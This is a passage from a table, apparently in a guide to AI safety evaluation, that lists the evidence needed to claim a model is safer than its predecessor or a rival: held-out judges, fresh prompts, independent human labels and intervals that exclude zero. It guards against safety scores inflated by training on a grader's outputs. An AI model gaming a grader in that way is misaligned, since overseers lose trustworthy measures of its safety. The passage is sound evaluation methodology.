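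| Safer than its predecessor, after training on a related grader's text or scores | As above, plus a held-out judge and new prompts | As above, with more labels on passed outputs, from qualified people whose judgments did not shape the training |
| Safer than a rival | At least one judge from neither company's family; the same prompts and comparable settings for both models | Samples from both models, which the same reviewers label in one batch; a separate correction for each model; an interval for the difference that excludes zero |
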